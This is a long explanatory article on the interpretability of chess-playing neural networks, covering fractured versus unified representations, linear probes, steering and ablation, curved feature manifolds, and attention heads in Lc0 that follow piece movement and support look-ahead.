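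Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition is probably a consequence of fracture and entanglement. In the toy models, however, sparse features share dimensions because this lowers the error. Overlapping directions alone are therefore not a sign that training has gone wrong.

*Questioning Representational Optimism* is a position paper, and its main experiments have narrow conditions. Each network draws one picture, and the training data include every pixel, so a network can get a perfect result by memorising the picture, and the error does not penalise it for missing the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call conventional gradient descent, with a fixed architecture and a single target. The Picbreeder networks also had an unusual advantage, because people kept choosing pictures whose variations they found interesting. This favoured networks in which small changes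 to the weights had sensible effects, which is what the weight tests measure.

### What could reconcile the two results

Shai and colleagues cite the fracture hypothesis and present their own findings as a reason for optimism. The two sets of results are compatible, however, because the experiments differ in task and measurement. The five machines appeared in a huge number of combinations, and tracking them separately saved more than 200 dimensions, whereas the skull appeared only once. Shai and colleagues also measured subspaces of activations, while Kumar and colleagues mainly studied what each neuron and weight does.

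More data might therefore turn a fractured representation into a unified one. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually learns that skulls are symmetrical. They doubt that data alone would be enough, because some subjects will always have few examples. They also emphasise the order of learning. The skull's ancestors in Picbreeder became symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so later features could build on that symmetry. The search method seems to matter less. When researchers gave a similar evolutionary algorithm a Picbreeder picture as a fixed target, it produced networks larger than the original, which may be a sign of fracture.

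A network's architecture can rule out some kinds of fracture. AlphaZero applies the same filters to every square, so it cannot learn one filter for the queenside and another for the kingside. It could still learn separate filters for two cases of the same idea, such as rook attacks and queen attacks.

Whether a unified representation survives further training depends on the new examples. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the function $y = |x|$ as a simple case. A network can calculate it as

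$$y = k\,\big[\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)\big]$$

with $k = 1$. Changing $k$ changes the slope on both sides at once, so the network can learn a new slope from positive values of $x$ alone. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks towards a new pattern and back again using only part of the input range, then measured the damage elsewhere. Hand-built unified networks and Picbreeder networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch. Training fresh networks to imitate the unified representations also reduced forgetting, which suggests that the representation itself was responsible. But asymmetrical examples could break the shared structure, and so could a new slope too far from the old one, even though the network could in principle represent it by changing $k$.

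Gradient descent can also produce more regular representations if the training objective rewards them. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network alongside the main one. The second network was an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Its input was the main network's activations, and the main network minimised

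$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. To keep this error low, the main network has to make its activations easy to compress. Sheppard and colleagues standardised the activations first, so that the network could not reduce the error just by making them smaller. They also trained the autoencoder only on the activations it already reconstructed best, to stop it from adapting to irregular ones.

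Networks trained this way had visibly more regular hidden patterns when drawing a Picbreeder butterfly. Sheppard and colleagues then trained transformers on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With weight decay alone, a typical transformer fitted the training data in fewer than 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to reach 99 per cent accuracy on new problems. With the best version of the autoencoder added, the median run was about 12 times faster, measured in transformer training steps and excluding the work of training the autoencoder.

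Gradient descent does not always produce fractured representations, at least in small networks. It is less clear whether the autoencoder produces factored ones. Kumar and colleagues distinguish factoring from compression, because the most compact description of a skull might have no separate control for the mouth.

### Costs on activity and the bias of gradient descent

A penalty on activity gives a more exact reason for separation. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) assumes that the encoded features are independent and that neurons cannot have negative activity, as after a ReLU. It proves that, among representations with the same total variance, those with the lowest average squared activity encode at most one feature in each neuron.

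The knight's jumps illustrate why training produces separate directions. As before, let $n$ and $e$ stand for north–south and east–west, each 1 or −1, and suppose all four combinations are equally common. Both codes in the table use two neurons, each with a variance of 1, and each neuron needs an added constant large enough to keep its activity nonnegative.

| Code | First neuron | Second neuron | Total average squared activity |
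|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $n + 1$ | $e + 1$ | 4 |
| Mixed | $(n + e)/\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{2}$ | $(n - e)/\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{2}$ | 6 |

The mixed code incurs a larger activity penalty because its neurons must still work when both terms take their lowest values together. This explains why features might line up with individual neurons, whereas the dimension counts of Shai and colleagues apply equally to any rotation of the code. The explanation holds only if the network has some penalty on activity.

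The lowest values matter only if they occur together. If no jump went southwest, $n + e$ would never be negative, and a neuron could mix the two features without any added constant. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) compares pairs of datasets that differ by a single data point and finds that this point can determine whether the learned code is separate or mixed. The paper's conditions for separation depend on which combinations of values occur, and they predicted separation better than measures of statistical independence did.

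For chess moves, the two criteria can conflict. All 56 combinations of direction and distance occur in queen-style moves, which favours separate codes if training penalises activity. But the best distance often depends on the direction, so predicting the two separately loses information. By contrast, some combinations of piece and square never occur, since a pawn never stands on the first or last rank.

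Gradient descent may also favour shared directions without any added penalty. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if the activation vectors stay fixed and gradient descent trains only the readout vectors under an exponential loss, the differences between readout vectors for the same concept all come to point the same way. Cases in which the correct probability is zero dominate this process, because a softmax can approach zero only by making the gap between logits ever larger. Linear directions would also arise, much as they do for independent attributes in word vectors, if a concept changed the log-odds of words by the same amount in every context, but the paper calls this assumption too strict for language.

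Real training changes the activations too. Alignment within one concept also does not put different concepts at right angles. Programs that exclude illegal moves during training, such as the Lc0 transformers described earlier, remove an obvious source of zero probabilities.

Perfect alignment would even make the network worse at chess. If the difference between the readout vectors for north and east pointed in the same direction at every distance, then, ignoring biases, the network could not score both sound rook moves above both blunders. Additive readout vectors have the same limit.

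## How to find and test a direction in a trained network

Theory gives some reason to expect separate directions for the parts of a move, but researchers still have to look for them in each network. A general "knight-style move" direction is hard to find because AlphaZero's last layer has no readout vector for the whole family. No published experiment appears to have isolated such a direction in the activations of a chess network. If one exists, moving the activations along it should favour all eight knight jumps over queen-style moves in any position.

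A direction for knight-style moves is easy to confuse with directions for related features. Only knights make these moves, so "a knight stands here", "a knight can jump from here" and "a knight's jump from here is good" tend to be true of the same squares. Positions where a knight is pinned to its king can test whether the direction represents the knight's presence or its ability to move. Positions where a knight can move but another piece has the best move can test whether the direction represents that ability or the choice of move.

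### Reading the output weights

One method starts from the readout vectors in the policy head and needs no activations at all. Let $n_1, \dots, n_8$ be the knight-style vectors and $q_1, \dots, q_{56}$ the queen-style ones. An analyst can subtract the average of one family from the average of the other:

$$g = \frac{1}{8}\sum_j n_j - \frac{1}{56}\sum_i q_i$$

Anything that all 64 vectors share cancels out. In a head with 1×1 filters, adding $g$ to the activations on every square changes each logit by the dot product of its readout vector with $g$. Suppose this raises all the knight-style logits by 1 relative to the queen-style ones. If the knight moves had a combined probability of 20 per cent, it becomes

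$$\frac{0.2e}{0.2e + 0.8} \approx 40\%$$

Adding $g$ favours all eight knight jumps even in a network with no general direction. Suppose all 64 readout vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so the eight jumps have nothing in common. Each knight-style vector still has a dot product of 1/8 with $g$, and each queen-style vector has one of −1/56. Any eight types of move picked at random would give the same result, because the analyst created the general direction by averaging.

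A fairer test is to leave one jump out of the average and check whether its score also rises. The table compares the perpendicular vectors with those of an invented network in which any two knight-style vectors have a dot product of 0.25.

| Readout vectors | Change for the seven jumps in the average | Change for the jump left out | Change for queen-style moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All perpendicular | 0.143 | 0 | −0.018 |
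| Knight-style vectors overlap | 0.357 | 0.25 | −0.018 |

Only the second network's direction carries over to a jump that the analyst did not use. Even then, the analyst cannot tell from the weights whether the activations ever vary along $g$. If they never do, the shared part of the readout vectors has no effect on play.

### Finding directions in the activations

A researcher can find a direction by collecting activations from two groups of squares and subtracting one group's average from the other's. For a knight-style direction, one group could contain squares from which the search preferred a knight-style move, and the other squares from which it preferred a queen-style move. The resulting vector, called the difference of means, includes every average difference between the groups' activations, even those unrelated to move style. If 60 per cent of the knight-style examples come from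 openings but only 30 per cent of the queen-style examples do, the vector includes 0.3 times the average difference between opening positions and later ones.

Matched positions reduce this problem. The researcher could compare knights that should move with knights that should stay put, in positions with the same material at the same stage of the game. The difference between the two groups would still mix "a knight-style move is good" with "the piece here should move". Subtracting the corresponding difference for bishops would remove the part that applies to any piece.

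A linear probe is trained on labelled activations $h$ to find a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ predicts the label. The vector $w$ gives the direction, and the probe's accuracy is measured on new examples. However, a probe can find "knight-style" in a network that has no such feature, as with "north" in a local code. If the network has a separate unit for each of the eight knight jumps, the probe can put a weight of 1 on each of those units.

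The researcher has to leave all examples of one jump, such as "two north, one east", out of the probe's training and then test the probe on that jump, because new positions with the same eight jumps would not reveal the problem. The probe should recognise the omitted jump if the code has a shared knight-style feature, but it fails in the local code because it never learns a useful weight for that jump's unit.

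A researcher can use principal component analysis without labels by varying only one factor, as Shai and colleagues did with their hidden machines. For example, the researcher could keep a knight on d4 and put an undefended enemy queen on each of the eight squares it attacks in turn, so that the best jump changes each time. Once their average is subtracted, the eight activation vectors span at most seven dimensions. A local code would use all seven, while a code that adds up three two-way choices would use three. However, the queen's location changes along with the jump, so the components might describe that instead. Repeating the experiment with the knight on other squares would separate the two. A component can also account for much of the variation without affecting the network's moves.

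A sparse autoencoder is a network that performs dictionary learning, so it looks for many directions $d_i$ at once:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activities $f_i$, which keeps most of them at zero. The researcher then examines when each $f_i$ is active and gives it a name. Because the training objective doesn't refer to chess, "knight-style" could come out as eight separate directions, as part of a direction for "a knight goes to f3 in the opening", or not at all.

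### What probes found in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero. They programmed 116 of the concepts themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops, and took others from the evaluation function of the chess program Stockfish 8. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on another 30,000. A penalty on the weights forced the probes to use only a small part of a layer's activations.

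They repeated this for every block of the network at many points in training. By step 64,000 of a million, a probe on the tenth block explained more than 75 per cent of the variance in Stockfish's overall score. Many other concepts became more predictable from about step 32,000, and a second training run gave similar results. Accuracy for some concepts, such as threats, peaked in the early blocks and then fell sharply, so a researcher examining only the last layer could miss them.

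Probes trained on the raw input served as a control, showing what could be predicted before the network processed it. Probes trained to predict random numbers tested whether the method could fit arbitrary targets, and early checkpoints served as nearly untrained networks. Each player's piece counts were easy to predict from the input and from every layer throughout training, so a probe's success on that concept is not evidence that the network learned it. The same would apply to a probe for "a knight stands here", because AlphaZero's input includes a grid for knights.

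A probe can measure something other than its label. The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score included 12 positions that it rated as better for White than Stockfish did. White could take Black's queen in all 12. The probe seems to have relied partly on that threat, whose outcome Stockfish normally works out by searching further ahead.

McGrath and colleagues warn that their method measures correlation, so a probe may detect a confounder instead of the intended concept. Changing the position does not always help, because chess concepts depend on each other. For example, if a queen is pinned to its own king, moving it out of danger would expose the king to check. They suggest changing the activations instead, although this could push the network into states that never occur in play.

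The researchers also measured how individual units varied with the pieces on the board across 1.4 million grandmaster positions. In the first layer, a few units responded to either a bishop or a queen on a particular square, and others to either a rook or a queen. These units group pieces by how they move, so they are closer to a feature for a family of moves than anything a probe for a single piece would find. The published examples include no such unit for knights, but they are only the first five the researchers identified around one square.

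*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* started from the network instead of from human concepts. It looked for directions that separate the lines of play AlphaZero's search preferred from those it rejected, and used these directions to select positions for four grandmasters to study. All four improved at solving positions of the same kind. This suggests that the directions correspond to patterns people can learn, though four players are a small sample. The improvement does not show that AlphaZero uses those directions to choose its moves.

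### From prediction to intervention

To test whether a network uses a direction, an experimenter has to change the activations and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of the direction $v$, and ablation removes whatever lies along it. If $v$ has length 1, these are

$$h \to h + \alpha v \qquad \text{and} \qquad h \to h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Ablation can set the component along $v$ to its average value instead of zero, which keeps the activations more typical. Patching replaces some or all of the activations with those from another input.

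Each kind of change can give misleading results. If $\alpha$ is too large, steering may disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the feature. Ablation may have no effect because another part of the network carries the same information. In a network with superposition, ablation can also damage features that overlap with $v$. Patching a whole activation vector also transfers every other difference between the two inputs.

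To test the knight-style direction, the experimenter would estimate $v$ with one of the jumps left out, then add it to the activations on a knight's square. The logit for the omitted jump should rise. It could also rise if $v$ represented only "move this piece", so the experimenter should add the same vector to the activations on a bishop's square. If the logits for all of the bishop's moves rise just as much, the direction is not specific to knights. A knight-style direction should raise the logits for the jumps above those for the queen-style moves from the same square. A bishop can't make these jumps, so it is best to read the logits before the program removes illegal moves.

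The usual control is a random direction of the same length, but almost any direction connected with moves will do better, because in 256 dimensions a random unit vector typically has a dot product of only about 1/16 with any given readout vector of length 1. Stronger controls are directions estimated in the same way from random groups of eight move types, or a direction for bishops. Repeating the procedure on an untrained network shows how much of the result comes from the architecture and the input.

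### Editing a language model's chessboard

The 2026 preprint *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* tests directions by intervening in a 12-layer language model that plays chess. The model was trained on 94 million online games, written only as lists of moves, without the rules or any view of the board. Each move's starting square and destination are separate tokens. The model's top prediction was legal 99.9 per cent of the time.

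Linear probes predicted the contents of each square from the model's activations. To test the probes, the experimenters took the piece on the square the model had chosen and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square from the activations. They scaled the edit to half the size of the normalised activations, then measured how much probability the model gave to moves that would be legal if the piece were gone.

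| Edit | Average probability of moves legal without the piece |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Vector from a linear probe | 88.8% |
| Vectors from sparse autoencoders | Slightly above 41% |

The preprint's abstract reports average probabilities, 88 per cent for linear probes and 41 per cent for autoencoders, as success rates. They do not measure the share of edits that worked. The unedited model already scores 41.0 per cent, because it gives that much probability to moves by other pieces. The autoencoder edits therefore had almost no effect.

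The linear-probe edits changed the model's top choice in 99.95 per cent of roughly 498,000 tests, while random vectors of the same length changed it only 1.25 per cent of the time. This result does not fully show that the model treated the piece as missing, because a model that avoided moving the chosen piece and spread its probability among its other moves would also score highly.

One example is harder to explain that way. After White's king pawn and Black's queen pawn each advanced two squares, the model gave a 75.8 per cent probability to White's pawn on e4 capturing the pawn on d5. The experimenters then edited four other squares to move Black's pawn from d5 back to d7 and another from e7 to e5. On the edited board, the pawn on e4 is blocked and has nothing to capture. The probability of moving it fell almost to zero, although the edit included no vector for e4, and the model gave 76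 per cent to a move by the pawn on d2. This is a single demonstration, but it tests a consequence of the edit that the probes' training did not directly involve.

Probes read the board most accurately from layers 7 and 8, but edits to the model's representation of it worked best between layers 3 and 7. The preprint suggests that an early edit comes before the model has computed the board state, and a late edit comes after other parts of the network have used the information. A high average success rate can also hide failures. Edits to remove a black queen from White's back rank worked worst, possibly because queens there often come from promotions, which are rare in the training data.

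The preprint also reports that the probe vector for a piece of a given colour is close to the sum of separate vectors for the piece and the colour. For example, the vector for "white knight" is close to "white" plus "knight". The preprint compares each combined vector with every possible sum using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and the matching sum always has the highest similarity.

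A local code could also pass that comparison. Suppose the 12 combinations of piece and colour have perpendicular vectors of length 1, the "knight" vector is the average of the two knights, and the "white" vector is the average of the six white pieces. The similarity between "white knight" and the matching sum is then 0.73, compared with 0.55 for "knight" plus "black" and less for every other sum. The comparison is therefore evidence of a shared knight feature only if the similarities to the matching sums are well above 0.73. Even then, the feature would represent a knight standing on a square, not a knight-style move.

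Directions can also represent properties of a whole game. The preprint cites Karvonen (2024), who changed the skill of a chess-playing language model using differences between its activations and improved its win rate. Skill affects many moves, so a change in win rate is a broader test than a change in one square. This test is also less exact, because skill has no single correct set of moves to compare with the output.

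The failed autoencoder edits do not settle whether autoencoders can find useful directions. The preprint used one autoencoder per layer, each with 12,288 dictionary vectors for activations of 768 numbers. Probes built on these autoencoders were also poor at identifying the board state, and at best matched a linear probe on layer 3. The preprint attributes this to the training objective, which rewards good reconstruction rather than the distinctions that matter in chess. But in a language model, researchers used an autoencoder to find a representation that held up under intervention, although it was a circle rather than a single direction.

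### When a single direction is the wrong shape

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar dictionary vectors from autoencoders and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the circles of weekdays and months mentioned earlier. They count a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together.

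Whether the knight's jumps fit this definition depends on how the network encodes them. If it stores the three two-way choices along three axes, and the choices are independent, the code splits into three one-dimensional features. If it stores the jumps by their coordinates, such as (1, 2) for "two north, one east", the jumps all lie on a circle of radius $\sqrt{5}$. The coordinates are not independent, because a step of two along one axis always means a step of one along the other.

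The eight points on this circle add up to zero, so the average over the jumps would have no component in the plane where the network stores them. The same is true of the difference of means between the two families, so removing the resulting "knight-style" direction would leave the choice of jump intact. To test this code, an experimenter has to move the activations around the circle.

Engels and colleagues did this for weekdays. They asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and fitted a circle to the activations for the day in the question. They then moved the activations to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. Having such a circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it. GPT-2 has one for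 weekdays but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, while Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly.

The plane that the autoencoder found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B was slightly less effective there than one fitted directly to the activations. The new day's logit exceeded the original day's by an average of 2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and 2.58 with the directly fitted one. But when Engels and colleagues applied both planes to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still produced a lead of 2.32, while the directly fitted plane had almost no effect. They also point out that if some features have several dimensions, individual autoencoder vectors may be the wrong units for explaining a model.

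Distances have an order but no cycle, so they raise a different problem. Suppose a network represents a move of $r$ squares by the point $(r, r^2)$. A probe that reads only the first number predicts the distance perfectly. An experimenter who goes halfway along the straight line from distance one, at (1, 1), to distance seven, at (7, 49), reaches (4, 25). The probe predicts a distance of four there, but the network represents that distance by (4, 16). The later layers may never have received anything like (4, 25), or the network may use such points to represent uncertainty between one and seven.

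*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a curve of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model. When text has lines of a fixed width, the model has to track how many characters it has written since the last line break. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 followed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe could still explain 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count, so a probe's good fit doesn't show that the model uses a single direction.

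A curve helps because one dimension leaves too little room to tell the counts apart, and a separate dimension for each count would be wasteful. Gurnee and colleagues used an autoencoder-like dictionary that described the curve with ten features, each active over a range of counts. In a chess network, one feature might similarly be active for distances of one to three squares and another for two to five. A researcher could easily mistake these parts of one scale for separate facts about moves.

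Gurnee and colleagues then checked that the model used the curve. Removing its subspace made predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break, and they compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size. They also replaced the average activation for the actual count of 42 with the average for other counts:

$$h \to h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average activation at count $c$. Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter where the model broke the line. A chess experiment could similarly replace the average for "three squares north" with the average for "five squares north", without assuming that distances lie on a straight line.

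Replacing one average with another only tests the end points. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the points in between. They fitted curves through the average activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays, months, letters and ages. They then moved the activations from one value to another, in a straight line or along the curve, and measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model normally produces.

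| Task | Deviation along a straight line | Deviation along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The model's answer passed through the values in order along the curve, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, but tended to jump between distant values along the straight line. Goodfire, the company behind much of the work, reports in its summary *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* that the straight path could also produce words that were not weekdays. Both paths start and end at the same points, so the curve's advantage matters mainly for intermediate values. An experimenter who only wants to change "three squares" to "six squares" may not need the curve.

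As a further check, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring the activations to lie on the fitted curve. In all four tasks, the resulting paths were closer to the curve than a straight line was, although the match was weaker for ages than for the other tasks.

The best direction for steering can also change across activation space. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found this in a small Llama model for traits such as humour and power-seeking, and steering along a curve helped most where the activations were most curved. A knight-style direction estimated from openings might therefore fail in endgames even if the network represents knight-style moves in both. The experimenter should estimate the direction separately in each phase of the game before concluding that it does not exist.

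A curved representation can still keep its parts separate. Wurgaft and colleagues also gave the model sequences from a random walk on an invented 5 × 5 grid of words, so it had to learn from the text which words were neighbours. The activations formed a curved surface with two coordinates. Moving along one coordinate shifted the predicted location almost entirely horizontally, and moving along the other shifted it almost entirely vertically.

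They found a similar match between activations and outputs for a 9 × 9 cylinder, where one coordinate goes round in a circle and the other runs from end to end. Queen-style moves also fit on a cylinder, with eight compass directions around it and seven distances along it. An experimenter could fit a cylinder to a chess network's activations with some of the 56 combinations of direction and distance left out. If the network represents direction and distance separately, moving around the cylinder should change the move's direction but not its distance, even at the missing combinations.

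## Attention heads that follow piece movement, and how a network scores a fork

Many facts about a chess position involve two squares, such as whether a knight attacks a queen. In a transformer with one token per square, it is mainly the attention heads that combine information from different squares, and an experimenter can switch off each head separately. In chess networks, many heads follow the moves of a single type of piece.

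### How a head can link squares a knight's move apart

With query vectors $q$ and key vectors $k$, the weight a head gives to what it copies from square $t$ to square $s$ is

$$a_{s,t} = \frac{e^{\,q_s \cdot k_t + B_{s,t}}}{\sum_u e^{\,q_s \cdot k_u + B_{s,u}}}$$

This leaves out a scaling factor. Some chess networks add the bias $B_{s,t}$, a number for the pair of squares, but a plain transformer does not.

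Without the bias, the geometry has to come from the queries and keys. Let $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ be the differences in file and rank between the two squares. The squares are a knight's move apart exactly when $\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2 = 5$, because 1 + 4 is the only way to write 5 as a sum of two squares. A head can therefore follow a knight if its score is highest when this equation holds. Similar formulas work for rooks and bishops.

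| Piece | Score | Where the score is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | $-c\,(\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2 - 5)^2$ | The knight's jumps |
| Rook | $-c\,(\Delta x\,\Delta y)^2$ | The same file or rank |
| Bishop | $-c\,(\Delta x^2 - \Delta y^2)^2$ | The same diagonals |

Each of these formulas multiplies out to a dot product of two eight-number vectors, plus a term that is the same for every $t$ and cancels in the softmax. With $c = 5$, the knight formula puts 99.7 per cent of the attention weight from e4 on the eight squares a knight can reach from there. These formulas are invented, and a trained network may use different ones, but they show that 32 numbers per query are more than enough for a head to follow piece movement.

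The remaining numbers can depend on the pieces. Suppose a head attending from e4 gives a score of 5 to the eight knight squares and 0 to all others, and adds 3 for a square with an enemy queen. The queen's square then receives 73 per cent of the weight if it is one of the eight, and less than 2 per cent if it is anywhere else. Adding the two scores before the softmax multiplies their effects, so the head responds strongly to a square only when its piece and its position both match.

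### Piece-movement heads in Lc0

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found attention heads that follow piece movement in an Lc0 transformer with 15 layers of 24 heads. They looked through attention patterns in random positions and picked out 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, or 78 of the 360 heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers. They chose the heads by eye, so another researcher might get somewhat different numbers. They list no queen heads, but bishop and rook heads together cover every queen-style move.

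The network's input already contains some of the geometry of piece movement. It gives each square a list of 64 ones and zeros, where a one marks a square that some type of piece could reach from there in one move. The list for e4 has 35 ones, 27 for queen-style moves and 8 for knight-style moves. The list does not show which ones belong to which style, so the network learned the division into knight, bishop and rook heads in training.

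Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network uses these heads to work out the consequences of future moves. They studied the network without its usual search, on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a much smaller network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each side's turn as one move.

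If the network looks ahead to that move, it must compute what a rook on h4 would attack. The experimenters set to zero the attention weights that carry information out of h4, but only in the rook heads. They left the link between h4 and the rook's starting square unchanged, so that the network could still represent the move itself. They then measured the log odds of the correct first move, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to that move.

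They ran the test on puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move. In 60 per cent of them, the log odds fell by at least 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking information from a random square had little effect. The first control matters most for modularity, because it indicates that a knight head cannot substitute for a rook head.

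The published effect combines all the pieces, so we can't tell from it whether knight heads matter as much as rook heads. Each test also changed more than 20 heads at once. The heads for one piece therefore seem to work as a module, but a single head might be redundant. Jenner and colleagues add that these heads probably have many simpler uses unrelated to look-ahead.

### One head that links future moves

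A different head, L12H12, had the largest effect when Jenner and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from a slightly altered position in which the correct move was no longer good. L12H12 often copies information from the square where the third move ends to the square where the first move ends. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, setting the attention weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

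The copied information seems to include the future move. A probe modelled on L12H12 predicted the destination square of the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights. The prediction was easier because the experimenters kept only puzzles in which the opponent had a fairly obvious reply. They also studied one line of play at a time, so their results do not show that the network compares several lines.

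Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles for the same network by which moves end on the same square. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move ended elsewhere. When all three moves ended on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The first two moves end on the same square in 83 per cent of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, but in only 47 per cent of the larger collection those puzzles came from. Jenner and colleagues' selection therefore favoured the kind of position in which L12H12 matters most.

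L12H12 also played a larger part when the line ended in checkmate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, mattered more in longer lines without checkmate. Cruz found similar patterns for the third and fifth moves, which suggests that the network reuses some of the same machinery to look different distances ahead. Probes predicted the seventh move only weakly, though better than in a random network.

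In 609 other puzzles, the network gave roughly equal probabilities to two first moves. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This is some evidence that the network considers alternatives, but Cruz could not tell whether it plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

Even when these heads work normally, the network can choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied this with a logit lens, which skips the contributions of all later layers and passes an earlier layer's activations through the policy head. This gives the move probabilities the network would produce if it stopped at that layer. Measured this way, the playing strength of the same Lc0 network rose from 351 Elo at the input to 2,268 at the end.

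In some puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles and repeated the look-ahead experiments on them. The square of the third move was still unusually important, and probes could still predict that move. After the last attention layer, 63.4 per cent of the solutions were still in place, so most of the losses occurred in the next layer, which processes each square separately.

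The correct moves were often sacrifices, but the network usually played a quiet move. Steering the activations away from concepts associated with safe play recovered 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. A head can therefore work correctly while another part of the network overrides its output.

### Attention biases that fit the chessboard

A plain transformer has to encode how pieces move in its queries and keys. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* describes two changes that made this easier, both of which treat squares a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart as close together, even when they are far apart on the board. The first gave each attention head 4,096 trainable biases, one for each pair of squares. With this change, the network played as well as one 50 per cent larger, with negligible loss of speed.

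These biases were the same in every position, but the links that matter depend on the board. For example, a bishop on a1 has much less influence on h8 if pawns block the diagonal. The second change, called smolgen, therefore compresses the whole position into a short vector and uses it to calculate new biases for every head. Lc0 reports that this reduced speed by 10 per cent but gave another gain equivalent to making the network 50 per cent larger. The network in the look-ahead studies uses smolgen, so its piece-movement heads did not arise in a plain transformer.

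Maia-3 and newer Lc0 networks use the same idea under the name Geometric Attention Bias. Monroe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of templates, each a 64 × 64 table of numbers. For head $h$, the bias is

$$B^{(h)} = \sum_k c^{(h)}_k\,T_k$$

All heads in all layers share the templates $T_k$, and the network calculates the amount $c^{(h)}_k$ of each template that head $h$ uses from the current position. If one template linked squares a knight's move apart, a head could become a knight head by using a lot of it, but the designers do not assign templates to pieces.

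One of their examples has a white rook on c1 and a pinned black knight on c5. In one head, the dot products are higher for important pieces, and the bias is higher for squares a rook's move away. Together they give the knight on c5 a high score, much as in the invented example with a queen.

To see whether this division is typical, Monroe and colleagues compared attention scores from 30,000 positions.

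| Average correlation | Bias | Dot products |
|---|---|---|
| Same square in different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares in the same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The bias depends mainly on the square, and the dot products depend mainly on the position. Both patterns are averages over many heads, so individual heads may differ. The biases also adapt somewhat. In one head of an Lc0 network, the bias covered a wide range of piece movement early in the game and mostly king moves near the end.

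A simpler alternative gives each head one bias value for each of the 15 × 15 = 225 displacements between squares. "Two north, one east" then has the same bias from every square, just as it has the same readout vector from every square in AlphaZero. Monroe and colleagues compared this method with the adaptive bias in small networks trained on Lc0's games. The baseline gave each square a learned vector and used no attention bias.

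| Information about location | Parameters | Relative playing strength | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per square | 3.67 million | 0 Elo | 61.0% |
| One bias per displacement | 3.67 million | 40 Elo | 63.2% |
| Geometric Attention Bias | 4.01 million | 83 Elo | 64.2% |

The adaptive bias did best, although its network was slightly larger. The bias for each displacement did not improve on the baseline at predicting human moves, but the adaptive bias raised accuracy from 54.7 to 55.4 per cent. The comparison tests the whole mechanism, so the gain could come from links that follow piece movement, from adapting those links to the position, or from both.

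### A head that confuses two pieces

Lc0's developers say that most heads in a later network, BT4, match the movement of a rook, bishop, knight, pawn or king, though they give no count. Some heads also identify which enemy pieces can move to a given square.

One head mistakenly links f6 to a black knight on d4, as though the knight could move there. The two squares are a bishop's move apart, so this knight cannot reach f6, but another black knight and a black bishop can. The developers suggest that the head checks separately whether a square is a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away, and whether it holds a type of piece that the network has already recorded at f6 as able to reach it. The knight on d4 passes both checks, even though it is a bishop's move away rather than a knight's.

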